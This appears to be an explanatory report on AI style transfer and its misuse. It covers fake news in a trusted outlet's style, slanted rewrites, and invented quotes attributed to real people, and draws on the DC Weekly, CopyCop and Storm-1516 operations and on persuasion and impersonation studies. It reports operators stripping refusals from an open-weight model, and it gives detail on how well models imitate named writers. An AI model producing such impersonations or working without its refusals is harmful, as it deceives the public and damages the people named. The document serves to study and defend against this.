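# AI-written fake news and invented political statements in an imitated style: risks and defences

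## What style transfer is and how it can be misused

Text style transfer is the rewriting of a text in a different style, for instance "formal" or "like the editorials of a certain newspaper", while keeping its content the same. Researchers developed the technique for everyday purposes such as making a curt request polite. Language models, AI systems that generate text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), now do it on request. They can also imitate a particular newspaper or politician, which lets people pass off a false story as reporting from a trusted source, or attribute invented remarks to a politician.

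*Deep Learning for Text Style Transfer* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2020), a survey of more than a hundred papers, gives a standard example in which the source is "Come and sit!", the target style is formal, and the output is "Please consider taking a seat." The system models p(x′ | a′, x), the probability of each possible rewrite x′ given the target style a′ and the source text x. A model that receives only the style can write anything that sounds formal, and Jin and colleagues treat that as a separate task. In style transfer, somebody supplies the content, which may be a deliberate lie.

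### How researchers score a rewrite

A good rewrite must do well on style strength (having the target style), content preservation (keeping the original meaning) and fluency (reading as natural language). Human raters can judge all three directly. In the rating form for *AuthorMix* (2026), a system for imitating authors, raters saw a sentence from a nineteenth-century English novel beside its rewrite. They graded how much of the meaning the rewrite kept and said whether it was fluent and grammatical. They then read five sentences by each of two authors and chose the author whose style the rewrite matched more closely.

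Human raters cost money and disagree with each other, so researchers also use automatic scores, each of which has a known flaw. To score style, they usually train a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, and count how many rewrites it assigns to the target style. Jin and colleagues point out that if the classifier is right only about 80% of the time, a perfect set of rewrites will score about 80%, while a worse system that happens to exploit the classifier's errors may score 90%. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025) notes that a system can also inflate its style score simply by returning random sentences from the target's own texts.

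The most common measure for content is BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a rewrite shares with a reference text. On informal-to-formal rewriting, a program that copies its input unchanged scores around 50 out of 100 against human-written references. Fluency scores are based on how well a language model predicts the text, and they favour common words over rare ones.

A high score for preserving meaning can also come with a low score for imitating style. *HyperStyler* (2026) describes a test in which raters compared each rewrite with the original text and picked whichever was closer to the target author. Rewrites by ParaGuide, which scored highest for preserving meaning, won only 44% of these comparisons, the lowest share of any system. The HyperStyler system won 61% but scored slightly lower than ParaGuide for meaning. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, won 47%, so raters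 found its rewrites no closer to the target than the originals.

### Why content and style do not separate cleanly

Style transfer assumes that a program can change how a text says something without changing what it says. Linguists separate the two by listing features that affect manner but carry little meaning, such as contractions or sentence length. Most work with neural networks instead compares two collections of text, treating whatever differs between them as style and whatever stays constant as content. A model can learn these differences from examples, but they include a good deal of content. Researchers have often used positive and negative restaurant reviews as two "styles", yet a program that turns a complaint about the soup into praise has changed the claim. Cloudera Fast Forward Labs' *Text Style Transfer* (2022) makes this objection to calling sentiment a style. Similarly, two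 newspapers differ in their sentence rhythm, but also in the topics they choose and the people they quote, and a model that learns "the style" from their archives will learn some of all three.

*Contextualizing Variation in Text Style Transfer Datasets* (2021) distinguishes two ways a rewrite can go wrong for this reason. It can keep the meaning but lose detail, as when a program turns a specialist's account into lay language and drops particulars that have no lay equivalent. It can also keep nearly all the detail but change the meaning, as with the soup.

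The overlap between style and subject matter can be roughly measured. Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, trained a program to recognise 203 computer scientists from the abstracts of their papers. It identified the right author for 53.2% of genuine abstracts, compared with 0.5% expected from guessing. The researchers then had a language model write new abstracts from bare outlines of the same papers, without any sample of the author's prose. The program still identified the right author 31.0% of the time, so it was recognising people partly by what they write about. When a model instead imitated the target author while describing somebody else's paper, recognition fell to 0.3%. Popp and colleagues warn against treating these figures as exact shares of style and content, since the last result might mean that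 the imitations were bad or that the program could not identify authors well without their usual topics. Either way, a fake remark about fishing quotas may look like the fisheries minister's to someone judging the text simply because of its topic.

Whether style can be separated from content remains an open question. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of machine-text detection in Russian, reviews work that found no such separation inside neural systems, as well as applied work that measures style shift separately and gets usable numbers. It adds that measures of content preservation do not exclude changes in style, which has led researchers to false conclusions about how good those measures are.

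### From sentence pairs to one author's collected works

Early systems relied on templates and hand-made phrase lists. Jin and colleagues date the first neural style transfer to 2017. The simplest neural method works like translation and needs paired data, meaning the same sentence in both styles. Crowd workers rewrote 50,000 informal sentences from Yahoo Answers in a formal style, and researchers aligned 18,000 lines of Shakespeare with modern English versions. A model trained on one of these sets could do only that conversion.

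Few datasets pair sentences that say the same thing in different styles, so researchers found ways to work from two unmatched collections of text. Some programs delete the words typical of the source style and fill the gaps with words typical of the target style. Others convert a sentence into numbers, try to isolate the part that encodes style, and replace it. Researchers can also treat political slant as a style to convert, using a widely used dataset of 540,000 comments on the Facebook posts of Democratic and Republican members of the US Congress.

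Large language models removed the need for a separate system for each style. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, a model trained only to predict the next word of web pages, and called it "chameleon-like" because it continued any passage in the same style. Later models follow instructions. Steering a model with instructions and examples, without changing the model, is called prompting, and it works for any style that a user can describe or show.

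For a broad style such as "polite" or "tabloid", prompting is usually enough. Imitating an individual is harder. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested six models available in January 2026. Each model was given three product reviews by an ordinary Amazon customer and asked to review a different kind of product in that customer's style. This was repeated for 100 customers. An imitation counted as successful if a measure of writing style placed it as close to the customer's real reviews as two texts by one person normally are to each other. Google's Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 32.5% of cases, Claude Opus in 2.5%, Grok 4.1 Fast in 1.5% and the other three models never. Gemini's lead came largely from copying. With a simple prompt it reproduced 743 sentences exactly, while the customers' own reviews repeated only 58 from one group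 to another. Politicians may be easier to imitate than Amazon customers, since models have already been trained on a great deal of what they have said and written.

Fine-tuning, the further training of a model on chosen texts such as one author's works, can make a model much better at imitating a writer's style. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), graduates and students of leading US writing programmes competed with language models to imitate 50 prize-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. Readers with the same training then compared the passages without knowing which were machine-written. When the models worked from prompts, these readers strongly preferred the human imitations for faithfulness to the author's style, with an odds ratio of 0.16 (1 would mean no preference, and higher values favour the machine).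 After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of each of 30 authors, the ratio rose to 8.16, and an expert reader would now pick the machine's passage about 74% of the time. The size of an author's output made little difference within the range tested. The median cost was $81 per author.

These figures have limited application to politics because the machine was compared only with human imitators, never with the real author, and the targets were novelists and essayists. Fine-tuning on thin material also gives much poorer results. When Popp and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on a few abstracts from each of their 203 scientists, it came close to the genuine abstracts on the style measure, but the text became repetitive. An automated judge preferred its abstracts to the human originals only 38.1% of the time, against 97.9% for the same model with no style imitation. Decades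 of a politician's published speeches give an imitator far more material than a scientist's five abstracts. The small model was also open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers, outside the developer's supervision.

Most uses of style transfer are harmless or helpful. *A Survey of Text Style Transfer* (Mukherjee, Lango and colleagues, 2024) lists programs that put medical prose into plain words ("dyslipidemia" becomes "high cholesterol"), soften rude messages before they are posted, and make customer-service replies more polite. Style transfer can also protect whistleblowers and dissidents by removing habits of phrasing that would identify them. But hiding an author is closely related to impersonating someone, because both move a text away from its real author's style. The impersonator also moves it towards the style of a chosen person.

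### Three misuses

Public debate about machine-written "fake text" began with GPT-2. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full model and released a much smaller one, listing misleading news articles and online impersonation among the likely abuses. The Washington think tank Brookings warned that such a model could produce fake news without many human copywriters. Academic researchers soon built Grover, a model that wrote fake news, to study how to detect it.

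The Berkman Klein Center's *Could ‘fake text’ be the next global political threat?* reported the view of Yochai Benkler, a scholar at the Harvard centre, that the most damaging fake news comes from political extremists and trolls and works by stirring up hatred over subjects like immigration. On that view, a machine that produces false text in bulk adds little, because text was never in short supply. This is a good argument about quantity, but it has less force against imitation, where the forger gains the credibility of somebody else's name.

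This example of how imitation can go wrong is set in Dunmere, a made-up town with one swimming pool, a mayor called Tom Pellow and a newspaper, the *Dunmere Courier*, that most residents trust. On Tuesday the council votes six to three to close the pool for eight months so builders can replace the roof. The *Courier* reports this in its usual flat way, with the vote in the opening sentence and a quotation from each side.

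The simplest misuse is to write a false story in the style of a trusted news outlet. Someone types a false note saying that the council is really closing the pool because it found dangerous bacteria in the water and hid the results. A language model turns the note into a *Courier* article, with the paper's style of headline, its cautious verbs and a quotation from an unnamed "council source". The article is excellent style transfer because it is fluent, sounds like the *Courier* and preserves the content of the note exactly.

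To give a true story a hidden slant, someone could rewrite the *Courier*'s real report to open with "Pellow's council has shut Dunmere's only pool for most of a year, over the objections of three councillors." Each detail is correct, but the sentence leaves out the roof, so the closure looks like spite or neglect. Changing a single word can also slant a story. Cloudera Fast Forward Labs gives the example of a Wikipedia edit that replaced "revealed" with "alleged" in a sentence about a scandal. The reverse edit would present an accusation as fact. This kind of misuse exploits the blurred line between style and content, since the person ordering the rewrite can say that only the tone has changed. CopyCop, a covert influence network, has used language models to rewrite real news articles with a political slant.

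Both the bacteria story and the slanted report are restyled articles, meaning news texts, true or false, that have been put through style transfer. The remaining misuse is the invented statement, which attributes words to a real person who never said or wrote them. Pellow speaks in short sentences and often ends with "and that's that". A fake post appears under his photograph: "If folks want a swim, the sea is free. And that's that." The forger needed only one callous idea and a model that could phrase it as Pellow would. A fake article exploits the reputation of the *Courier*, but an invented statement can harm the supposed speaker, who, Gupta and Ishihara note, may face public criticism for something he or she did not write. Mukherjee and colleagues add a further use, in which the forger imitates how the intended readers talk to make the fake more persuasive to them.

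### Four questions for a checker

A resident of Dunmere who sees the remark about the sea can ask four questions about it, each requiring a different kind of evidence.

- Did Pellow say it? The evidence is a recording, a transcript or a notice on the council's own website. This is a matter of provenance, the record of where a text came from, who issued it and whether anyone has altered it.
- Does the wording match Pellow? Authorship verification tests whether the same person wrote a disputed text and a set of known texts.
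- Did a machine write it? A machine-text detector is a program that estimates whether a text came from a language model, whatever its truth.
- Is it true? Reporters and fact-checkers compare the claims with the world. A fake-news detector is a program that estimates whether a story is true or false, though such programs may react to a story's manner more than its facts, a weakness that the designers of a detector called SheepDog set out to repair.

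Whether a statement is true, whether the named person made it, whether a machine wrote it and whether it sounds like that person are separate questions. Suppose that Pellow's office asks a language model to draft the announcement of the closure, and that he reads it, approves it and publishes it under his name. The announcement is true and it is his, but because the phrasing is the model's, an authorship test might well fail to attribute it to him. Now suppose that a rival councillor, who has listened to Pellow for ten years, types the remark about the sea by hand. A machine-text detector that works perfectly will classify it as human-written, and the wording may match Pellow's closely, even though he never said it.

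Calling a quotation true can mean that the person said it or that what they said is correct. If Pellow says at a meeting that the roof repairs will cost nothing, a report that he said so is true even though his claim is false. Checking the quotation's provenance can show whether he said it, but not what the repairs will cost.

### Measuring how often a check is wrong

Programs that answer these questions make two kinds of mistakes. They flag texts they shouldn't, and they miss texts they should flag. Suppose the *Courier* runs a machine-text detector on 1,000 letters to the editor. Language models wrote 100 of them, but the staff don't know this. The counts below are invented for illustration.

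| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Written by people | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of innocent texts that the detector wrongly flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Recall is the share of the targets that it finds, 80 out of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of its flags that are right, 80 out of 125, or 64%. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.71, and it is low if either of them is low. Accuracy, the share of all 1,000 letters that the detector sorts correctly, is 93.5%, but a detector that never flagged anything would score 90%.

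A detector's precision depends heavily on how common its targets are. If language models had written only 10 of the 1,000 letters, the same detector would catch 8 of them and wrongly flag about 50 of the other 990. Its precision would drop from 64% to about 14%.

Even a very good test becomes less precise when true matches are rare. Popp and colleagues used a language model to check whether an abstract and an introduction came from the same paper, and tried it on 1,232 matching pairs and 1,232 mismatched ones. It recognised 1,216 of the matches and wrongly accepted 2 of the mismatches, giving a precision of 99.8%, a recall of 98.7%, an F1 of 0.99 and a false positive rate of 0.16%. If only one pair in a thousand had been a match, instead of half, the same error rates would give a precision of about 38%, so most of the matches it reported would be wrong.

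## What known influence operations have done with it

The most complete record of restyled articles in a covert political operation comes from DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet. It had fictional reporters and used an off-the-shelf news template. In December 2023 the BBC and the Media Forensics Hub, a research group at Clemson University, exposed it as part of a Russian operation. The Clemson researchers had already downloaded almost everything on the site, so they could compare its articles from before and after its operators began using a language model.

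### From copied articles to rewritten ones

Until September 2023, DC Weekly plagiarised its articles word for word from other sites, sometimes replacing the original outlet's name with its own. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, traced every story from that period to a small group of sources, mainly The Gateway Pundit, a hard-right American site, and RT, the Russian state broadcaster.

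On 20 September, DC Weekly's operators began putting stolen stories through a language model. Searching for a phrase from an article no longer turned up the original, but the article often had the same facts, people, quotations and pictures as a story another outlet had run that day. One article from the first day carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it, with a disclaimer on behalf of Fox News. Most stories now came from Fox News and from Russian state media, whose articles the model also translated.

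In a small number of articles, the operators mistakenly published notes in which the model restated its instructions. They had asked for a cynical tone towards the American government and NATO, and for coverage that favoured Republicans and Donald Trump over Democrats and Joe Biden. Other leftover notes contained a score for the source article's importance and a sentence explaining it. A Fox News story about alleged abuses at the US tax authority scored 75. Wack and colleagues infer that the operators used these scores to decide what to publish.

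The notes are good evidence because nobody has to guess from the prose whether a machine wrote it. They also show that the operators wanted the style transfer to produce a political slant and a matching tone. In Dunmere, the equivalent would be the slanted report about the pool closure. DC Weekly also published more than a dozen completely invented stories, largely about Ukrainian corruption, including a claim that President Volodymyr Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated that claim. The rewritten news made the site look like a working newspaper to anyone who followed a link to the yacht story.

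Similar sites soon appeared under names such as the *Miami Chronicle* and the *Boston Times*. Recorded Future, a company that sells intelligence about online threats, called the network CopyCop. The company's report *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024) connected twelve sites through their security certificates, page templates, servers and invented journalists. By March 2024 the sites had published over 19,000 articles, not counting DC Weekly's, and each site appeared to add new ones automatically every hour. On a British-themed site, more than 90 articles taken from the French outlets La Croix and TV5Monde also contained leftover instructions to take a conservative line against President Emmanuel Macron's government on behalf of working-class French people.

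The network then grew quickly. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counted at least 200 new sites that year, plus 94 that had targeted Germany's February election, roughly 300 in all. Some published in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, and one group posed as a fact-checking organisation. Of 35 American-themed sites that the operators registered on a single day in January 2025, only six had carried the network's own invented stories or appeared on social media. The other 29 only republished rewritten news.

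By then the operators had probably stopped relying on OpenAI. Recorded Future concluded that they were running versions of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, on their own servers, with the built-in refusals removed. Part of the evidence comes from John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer who fled to Russia in 2016 and whom several investigations identify as the operator of the sites. At a meeting in Moscow in January 2025, he complained that there were no good models for promoting Russian news and mentioned an uncensored version of Llama. A French television interview later showed one of his scripts, which starts software for running models locally. The *Washington Post* and the US Treasury say that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, paid for his servers. Dougan says that he owns the sites and that they are not part of a Russian operation.

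The operators ran the model on their own servers, where an account ban couldn't stop them, but it seems to have worked badly. Articles from 2025 still contained stray messages, including requests for clarification from the operator. Recorded Future suggests that removing the model's refusals had damaged its ability to follow instructions.

### How far other investigators agree

Recorded Future has a commercial reason to make threats look large, so its findings need to be compared with those of groups that don't sell protection. The Clemson researchers found the network first. VIGINUM, the French state agency that detects foreign manipulation online, investigated it separately, though the agency has an interest of its own because the network attacks the French government. All three connected the sites to Dougan and found them filled with machine-rewritten news.

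VIGINUM's full report, which France's defence secretariat (SGDSN) issued in May 2025, ties 293 sites to the network. Recorded Future's count is very close, at 300, but covers only sites from 2025. VIGINUM's includes every site since March 2017, live or dead, and some of these were Dougan's personal projects. Neither count shows how many of the sites had readers.

The investigators also define the network differently. Storm-1516 is Microsoft's name for a Russian operation that invents and spreads stories, and Recorded Future now uses CopyCop as another name for it. France's VIGINUM treats CopyCop as a set of websites that Storm-1516 uses and other Russian operations sometimes borrow. VIGINUM's distinction is more helpful for judging what language models have contributed, because it separates the mass rewriting of news from the invention of stories.

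VIGINUM analysed 77 Storm-1516 operations between August 2023 and 5 March 2025. In 45 of them, the false story first appeared on throwaway social media accounts, often in a video of a supposed whistleblower. At least 18 began on CopyCop sites or associated accounts. The operators then paid news sites abroad, mostly in Africa and the Middle East, to run articles about the story, and pro-Russian influencers repeated it. If the CopyCop sites hadn't started the story, they almost always published it at this stage. Alliance4Europe, a non-profit group that studied Storm-1516 in Moldova, similarly found that mass-generated text provided cover for the sites that spread the operation's stories.

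It is less certain who directs all this, and DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) sets out the competing attributions. Microsoft considers Storm-1516 a likely offshoot of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian "troll factory" that interfered in the 2016 US election. The US Treasury has sanctioned a Moscow think tank, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, for directing and funding fakes about candidates in the 2024 election. VIGINUM could not confirm that the think tank was directly involved, although it found close links between it, Dougan and a suspected GRU officer.

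### What the language model changed at DC Weekly

Wack and colleagues used DC Weekly's sudden switch to AI as a natural experiment, analysing 22,889 articles that the site published between April and November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as before. Output had dropped in the two months before the switch, so the researchers used the busier months before that drop as their baseline to avoid exaggerating the effect.

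Easier writing cannot be the whole explanation, since pasting in a stolen article takes even less work than having a model rewrite it. Wack and colleagues point to the importance scores as a sign that the operators had also automated the choice of stories. They acknowledge that other parts of the operation may have changed at the same time. The figure is therefore best read as the effect of a new production system that included a language model.

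Individual articles also mixed more subjects after the switch. The researchers used a program that sorts the words of a collection into topics, 28 in this case, and estimates each topic's share of each article. From these shares they calculated the article's entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of topic i. Entropy is zero for an article that stays within one topic, and it rises as the article spreads across more of them. The average rose by about 55%, from 0.29 before the switch to 0.45 after it, although Wack and colleagues call this almost double. Because this is an average over single articles, it doesn't show whether the site as a whole covered more subjects. A model that added criticism of NATO to a crime story would also raise the average.

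A second measurement is easier to interpret. Another language model scored each article from 0 to 1 on how well it fitted a description such as "the text mentions guns".

| Description | June 2023 (copied) | October 2023 (rewritten) |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Mentions crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| International news | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |

Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 could account for much of this, but guns and crime still came up considerably more than before when the researchers controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. They could not tell whether the operators had planned the shift or it was a by-product of the new sources.

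The change in sources may matter more than any of these scores. When the operators copied stories, they could only use outlets that already had the slant they wanted. With a language model, they could take a neutral story from a mainstream outlet, or a Russian one, and add the slant themselves.

### Whether machine-written propaganda persuades

In December 2021, before DC Weekly adopted AI, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues ran the first large test of persuasion, a survey of 8,221 American adults reported in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024). They took six short articles from covert campaigns that probably had Russian or Iranian state backing. For each, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two stating the article's main point, and three propaganda articles on other subjects as models of style and structure. GPT-3 wrote three versions of each article, 18 in total.

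Each respondent read articles on two of the six subjects and said whether they agreed with the main claim of each, for instance that Western sanctions had caused a shortage of medical supplies in Syria. They also said whether they agreed with the other four claims, without reading about them. Agreement was 24.4% among respondents who had not read about the claim, 47.4% among those who had read an original propaganda article, and 43.5% among those who had read a GPT-3 article.

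A small amount of human help closed the gap. Two of the 18 machine articles had failed to make the intended point, and without them agreement rose to 45.6%, statistically indistinguishable from the originals. Better-written instructions and examples brought it to 46.4%. When the researchers combined those instructions and examples with the most successful of the three versions on each subject, agreement reached 52.7%, higher than for the real propaganda. That last figure somewhat overstates how persuasive the machine articles were, because the researchers chose the most successful versions using the same survey answers, and some of those articles will have scored highest by luck.

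The originals also set a low standard, since only 38.7% of readers found them trustworthy and barely half thought them well written. GPT-3 is now a very old model. Goldstein and colleagues expected its successors to do better, and nothing in their experiment suggests a limit to that improvement.

Wack and colleagues then ran a similar test on articles that a real operation had published. To keep the subject constant, they randomly chose ten DC Weekly articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it. They showed them to a sample of Americans balanced by age, gender and politics, and analysed 880 responses. Articles from both periods substantially increased agreement with their main claims. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive than the rewritten ones, but the difference could be due to chance. Readers found the website equally credible in both periods.

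So the operators published far more without any measurable loss of quality, though a survey with ten articles on each side could miss a modest difference. The survey also tested the site's ordinary war coverage and was not designed to test the invented stories, such as the one about the yachts, that the operation existed to spread.

In both experiments, people read an article and gave their opinion straight away. This measures the article's effect on readers, but not how many people would have come across it on their own or whether readers would still have held the same opinion a month later.

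### False articles under real names

Unlike DC Weekly, which had to build a reputation from nothing, other Storm-1516 fakes use an existing one. On 5 February 2026, NewsGuard, an American company that tracks disinformation, alerted Victor Cousin, a reporter at *Le Parisien*, to a fake article that carried his name and photograph and accused Macron of links to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. According to The Economist's *How France learned to fight Russian disinformation* (2026), the forgers had already set up 91 other fake articles under Cousin's name, so that anyone who looked him up on the site would find a productive journalist.

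The site was a counterfeit of *France-Soir*, which Cousin doesn't work for, so readers who knew his employer had reason to be suspicious without any special software. Kyiv Post's *France Detects Russia-linked Epstein Smear Attempt Against Macron* adds that the US Justice Department's Epstein files don't contain the documents the article claimed to reveal. The site came down the same day, but the story already had more than a million views. A video version was still available on X when Reuters' *Pro-Russia disinformation falsely links Macron to Epstein, French government source says* (2026) appeared. Cousin went to the police. He thought VIGINUM's quick announcement had helped, because the press reported on the forgery and largely ignored the accusation.

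Some fakes combine a stolen byline with an invented statement. In 2025 a false news site ran an article under the name of Radu Dumitrescu, a real Romanian journalist. According to Recorded Future, the article quoted Ion Ceban, the mayor of Moldova's capital, as accusing President Maia Sandu of diverting American aid money. Ceban had not said this. Dumitrescu could deny writing the article, but only Ceban could deny the quote and only Sandu could deny the accusation.

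In 2026 a site imitating Eurosport's used the name of a Eurosport journalist to claim that the footballer Kylian Mbappé had blamed Macron for his departure from Paris Saint-Germain. EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers, found no verified information to support the claim, as it reported in *The departure of Kylian Mbappé from the PSG linked to Emmanuel Macron*. Another site, imitating that of the Institute for the Study of War, an American research organisation, published invented remarks by Western military figures about a new Russian missile.

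The operators have also used this method for revenge. In January 2024, a counterfeit BBC page smeared the BBC journalist Mike Wendling, weeks after he had reported on Dougan and DC Weekly. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) describes another fake BBC report, which connected Zelensky with a stolen Cézanne.

In all these cases the forgers copied things that a reader sees before the first sentence, such as a logo, a web address or a byline with a photograph. Investigators caught them through servers, registration records and false facts, which don't show how closely the prose resembled Cousin's or the BBC's, or whether the forgers tried to imitate it. The leftover instructions from DC Weekly and CopyCop concern political slant and tone rather than a particular writer's voice. Language models can now imitate a particular writer fairly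 well, but the evidence of such imitation still comes mostly from the laboratory.

### Text and video before the 2026 midterms

The operations that companies and journalists described in the months before the November 2026 US midterm elections relied mostly on video, images and very short texts. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably belonged to people in China. One group produced comments and comic strips blaming data centres for rising electricity bills, which the operators posted on X while posing as ordinary Americans. The other produced comments and cartoons attacking US tariffs and technology policy. Both groups addressed issues that matter to voters, but they targeted policy debates more than particular election contests. Most of the posts got little or no visible response.

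OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a group of accounts from Russia that the company banned in August. The accounts had been promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described community of experts based in Israel. Promoting a supposed source of expertise is closer to DC Weekly's method than to the cartoons.

Storm-1516 worked mainly with video. Microsoft recorded more than 1,000 AI-generated videos for the network in the first three months of 2026, according to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks*. That number covers more than the network's American work, so it doesn't show the ratio of text to video for the midterms, but it fits the network's earlier habits. VIGINUM counted at least twelve Storm-1516 operations against the 2024 US presidential election. In the best known, a video showed a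 man accusing Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president, of abusing him when he was a pupil. The man's face was probably an AI-generated copy of a real former pupil's. The video had over five million views on X within a day. VIGINUM believes the operators also recruited people for more than half of the 77 operations, to record a voice-over, play a whistleblower or appear in a staged scene.

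In this kind of work, text mainly supports the video. Somebody writes the script, and CopyCop's sites publish an article with the video embedded in it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video generators. In such a case the language model contributes a great deal to the fake, but the finished post contains hardly any of its prose for a reader to examine.

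### Whether text was ever in short supply

Language models have given influence operations little if those operations already had all the text they could use, and two works suggest that they did. *Network Propaganda* (Benkler, Faris and Roberts, 2018) traced the most damaging disinformation around the 2016 US election mainly to politicians and partisan mass media, which already have an audience and enough writers. It gave trolls and fringe sites a secondary part. *Misinformation Reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) makes the argument in terms of supply and demand. False stories are already plentiful, but most people see few of them because they get their news from mainstream outlets and aren't looking for anything else, while the minority who want such stories can easily find them. Additional stories would therefore mostly go unread, and better writing would add little because forgers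 could already write plausibly. Operations also still have to get their articles to readers, however little it costs to produce them.

Storm-1516's spending supports this, because the network has paid for an audience, and people don't usually pay for what they already have in abundance. The administrator of one American account on X admitted receiving $100 for posting a video that falsely showed Haitians voting illegally. *The South African*, a news site, acknowledged being paid about €620 for an article claiming that Germany would take in 1.9 million Kenyan workers. A French official told The Economist that the network now pays co-operating accounts by the click. Recorded Future also attributed CopyCop's rise in engagement in early 2024 to a small number of human-written stories. One of them claimed that Zelensky had bought a former home of King Charles, and a single post of that story drew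 over 250,000 views within a day.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) provides evidence from inside one operation. It describes accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, that generated social media posts in batches. Within the same batch, some posts received tens of thousands of views and others almost none. OpenAI concluded that the popularity of the posting account had probably mattered more than the AI-generated content. The comparison is useful because the same model wrote both the successful and the unsuccessful posts. However, it was not an experiment, and the operators may have given their best posts to their most popular accounts. OpenAI also sells the model and benefits if people think its output made little difference.

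According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, the Internet Research Agency employed 400 people in 2016 to publish almost 1,000 items a week at its peak. DC Weekly alone averaged about 650 articles a week over the eight months that Wack and colleagues studied. The comparison is rough, because stolen news takes much less work than the fake personas, memes and original posts that the agency also made. But VIGINUM holds one man, Dougan, responsible for registering and maintaining CopyCop's sites. He registered at least 84 of them on 10 May 2024, the day after Recorded Future published its first report on the network. Exposure of a site is a minor loss when filling one with articles takes so little work.

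Publishing in volume can also influence people who never read a whole article. Goldstein and colleagues point out that a model can word one claim in many different ways, so that it seems to come from many independent people. Fact-checkers, journalists and officials in Taiwan raised a similar concern in interviews for a 2025 study by Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, also called *Generative Propaganda*. They saw outright deception as one part of a broader effort to make certain views seem more common than they are. The researchers also interviewed influencers, political consultants and advertisers in India, who mostly wanted to persuade and often made their use of AI obvious, since deceiving people carried legal and reputational risks. AI saved effort, particularly in moving a message from one language or medium to another. People who agree to discuss their political advertising may not resemble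 covert operators, but CopyCop's expansion into Swahili and Turkish suggests that its operators found the same advantage.

Text on obscure websites, even those without human readers, may also reach people through chatbots' answers. NewsGuard's *Russian Propaganda Campaign Targets France with AI-Fabricated Scandals* cites an earlier audit in which leading Western chatbots repeated Storm-1516's false stories 32% of the time. NewsGuard attributes this to the network's fake local news sites and planted videos.

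Operators who produce well-written articles can also reach the existing readers of news sites instead of building their own audience. Two of the operations in OpenAI's February report did badly on social media but placed long articles on real regional news sites. One defended an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina, and its posts typically got fewer than ten reactions. The other praised Russia's role in Africa, and its most popular Facebook page had about 3,000 followers. Many of the African operation's articles appeared under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with his byline and no credible evidence that he exists. The person behind the account had asked ChatGPT to write in the style of a human journalist. OpenAI could not establish how the other operation got its articles onto Argentine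 sites, and money may have helped, as it did for Storm-1516. But whether or not a fee is involved, an editor is more likely to print a fluent, conventional opinion piece than a clumsy one.

The argument about demand and distribution is weakest when the target is one person. Simon, Altay and Mercier are concerned with effects on the public at large, but a fake can hurt the person it names without influencing the public. Cousin had to explain to the police that strangers had used his identity to attack the president, and he would have had to do so even if only a hundred people had read the article. A message meant to frighten someone needs to reach only that person. OpenAI's February report also describes an account held by somebody connected with Chinese law enforcement, whose files mentioned forged documents and messages from fake US officials meant to frighten critics of the government.

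The same is true in small places. The invented remark about swimming in the sea would damage Mayor Pellow if a few hundred Dunmere voters saw it, and they would share it without being paid. A local rival could have written it long before language models existed. A model helps a forger who has never heard Pellow speak, provided the imitation is good enough to fool people who have.

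## Whether readers can tell an imitation from the real speaker

An invented statement does harm when readers believe the named person said it. Researchers at the University of Passau in Germany tested whether readers would believe imitations of speakers on *Question Time*, a BBC1 programme in which a panel of politicians and other public figures answers questions from an audience. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024) reported in *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* that British readers found a language model's imitations more authentic than the panellists' real answers. *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2026), published in *PLOS One*, added further checks on the same experiment.

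### The Question Time experiment

The researchers took 520 answers by 112 panellists from 30 episodes broadcast in 2020 and 2021. About half the panellists were politicians, and the rest included business people, journalists, medical experts and writers. For each answer, the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo the audience member's question and the first paragraph of the panellist's Wikipedia article, and told it to reply as that person in about 200 words. They gave it no samples of the panellist's speech, so it had only that paragraph and whatever it had learned about the person in training. They used every reply rather than selecting the best.

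In June 2024, a representative sample of 948 British adults rated the answers on five-point scales. They knew that the material came from *Question Time*, but not that a machine had written some of it. Each person judged eight answers, in one of three set-ups:

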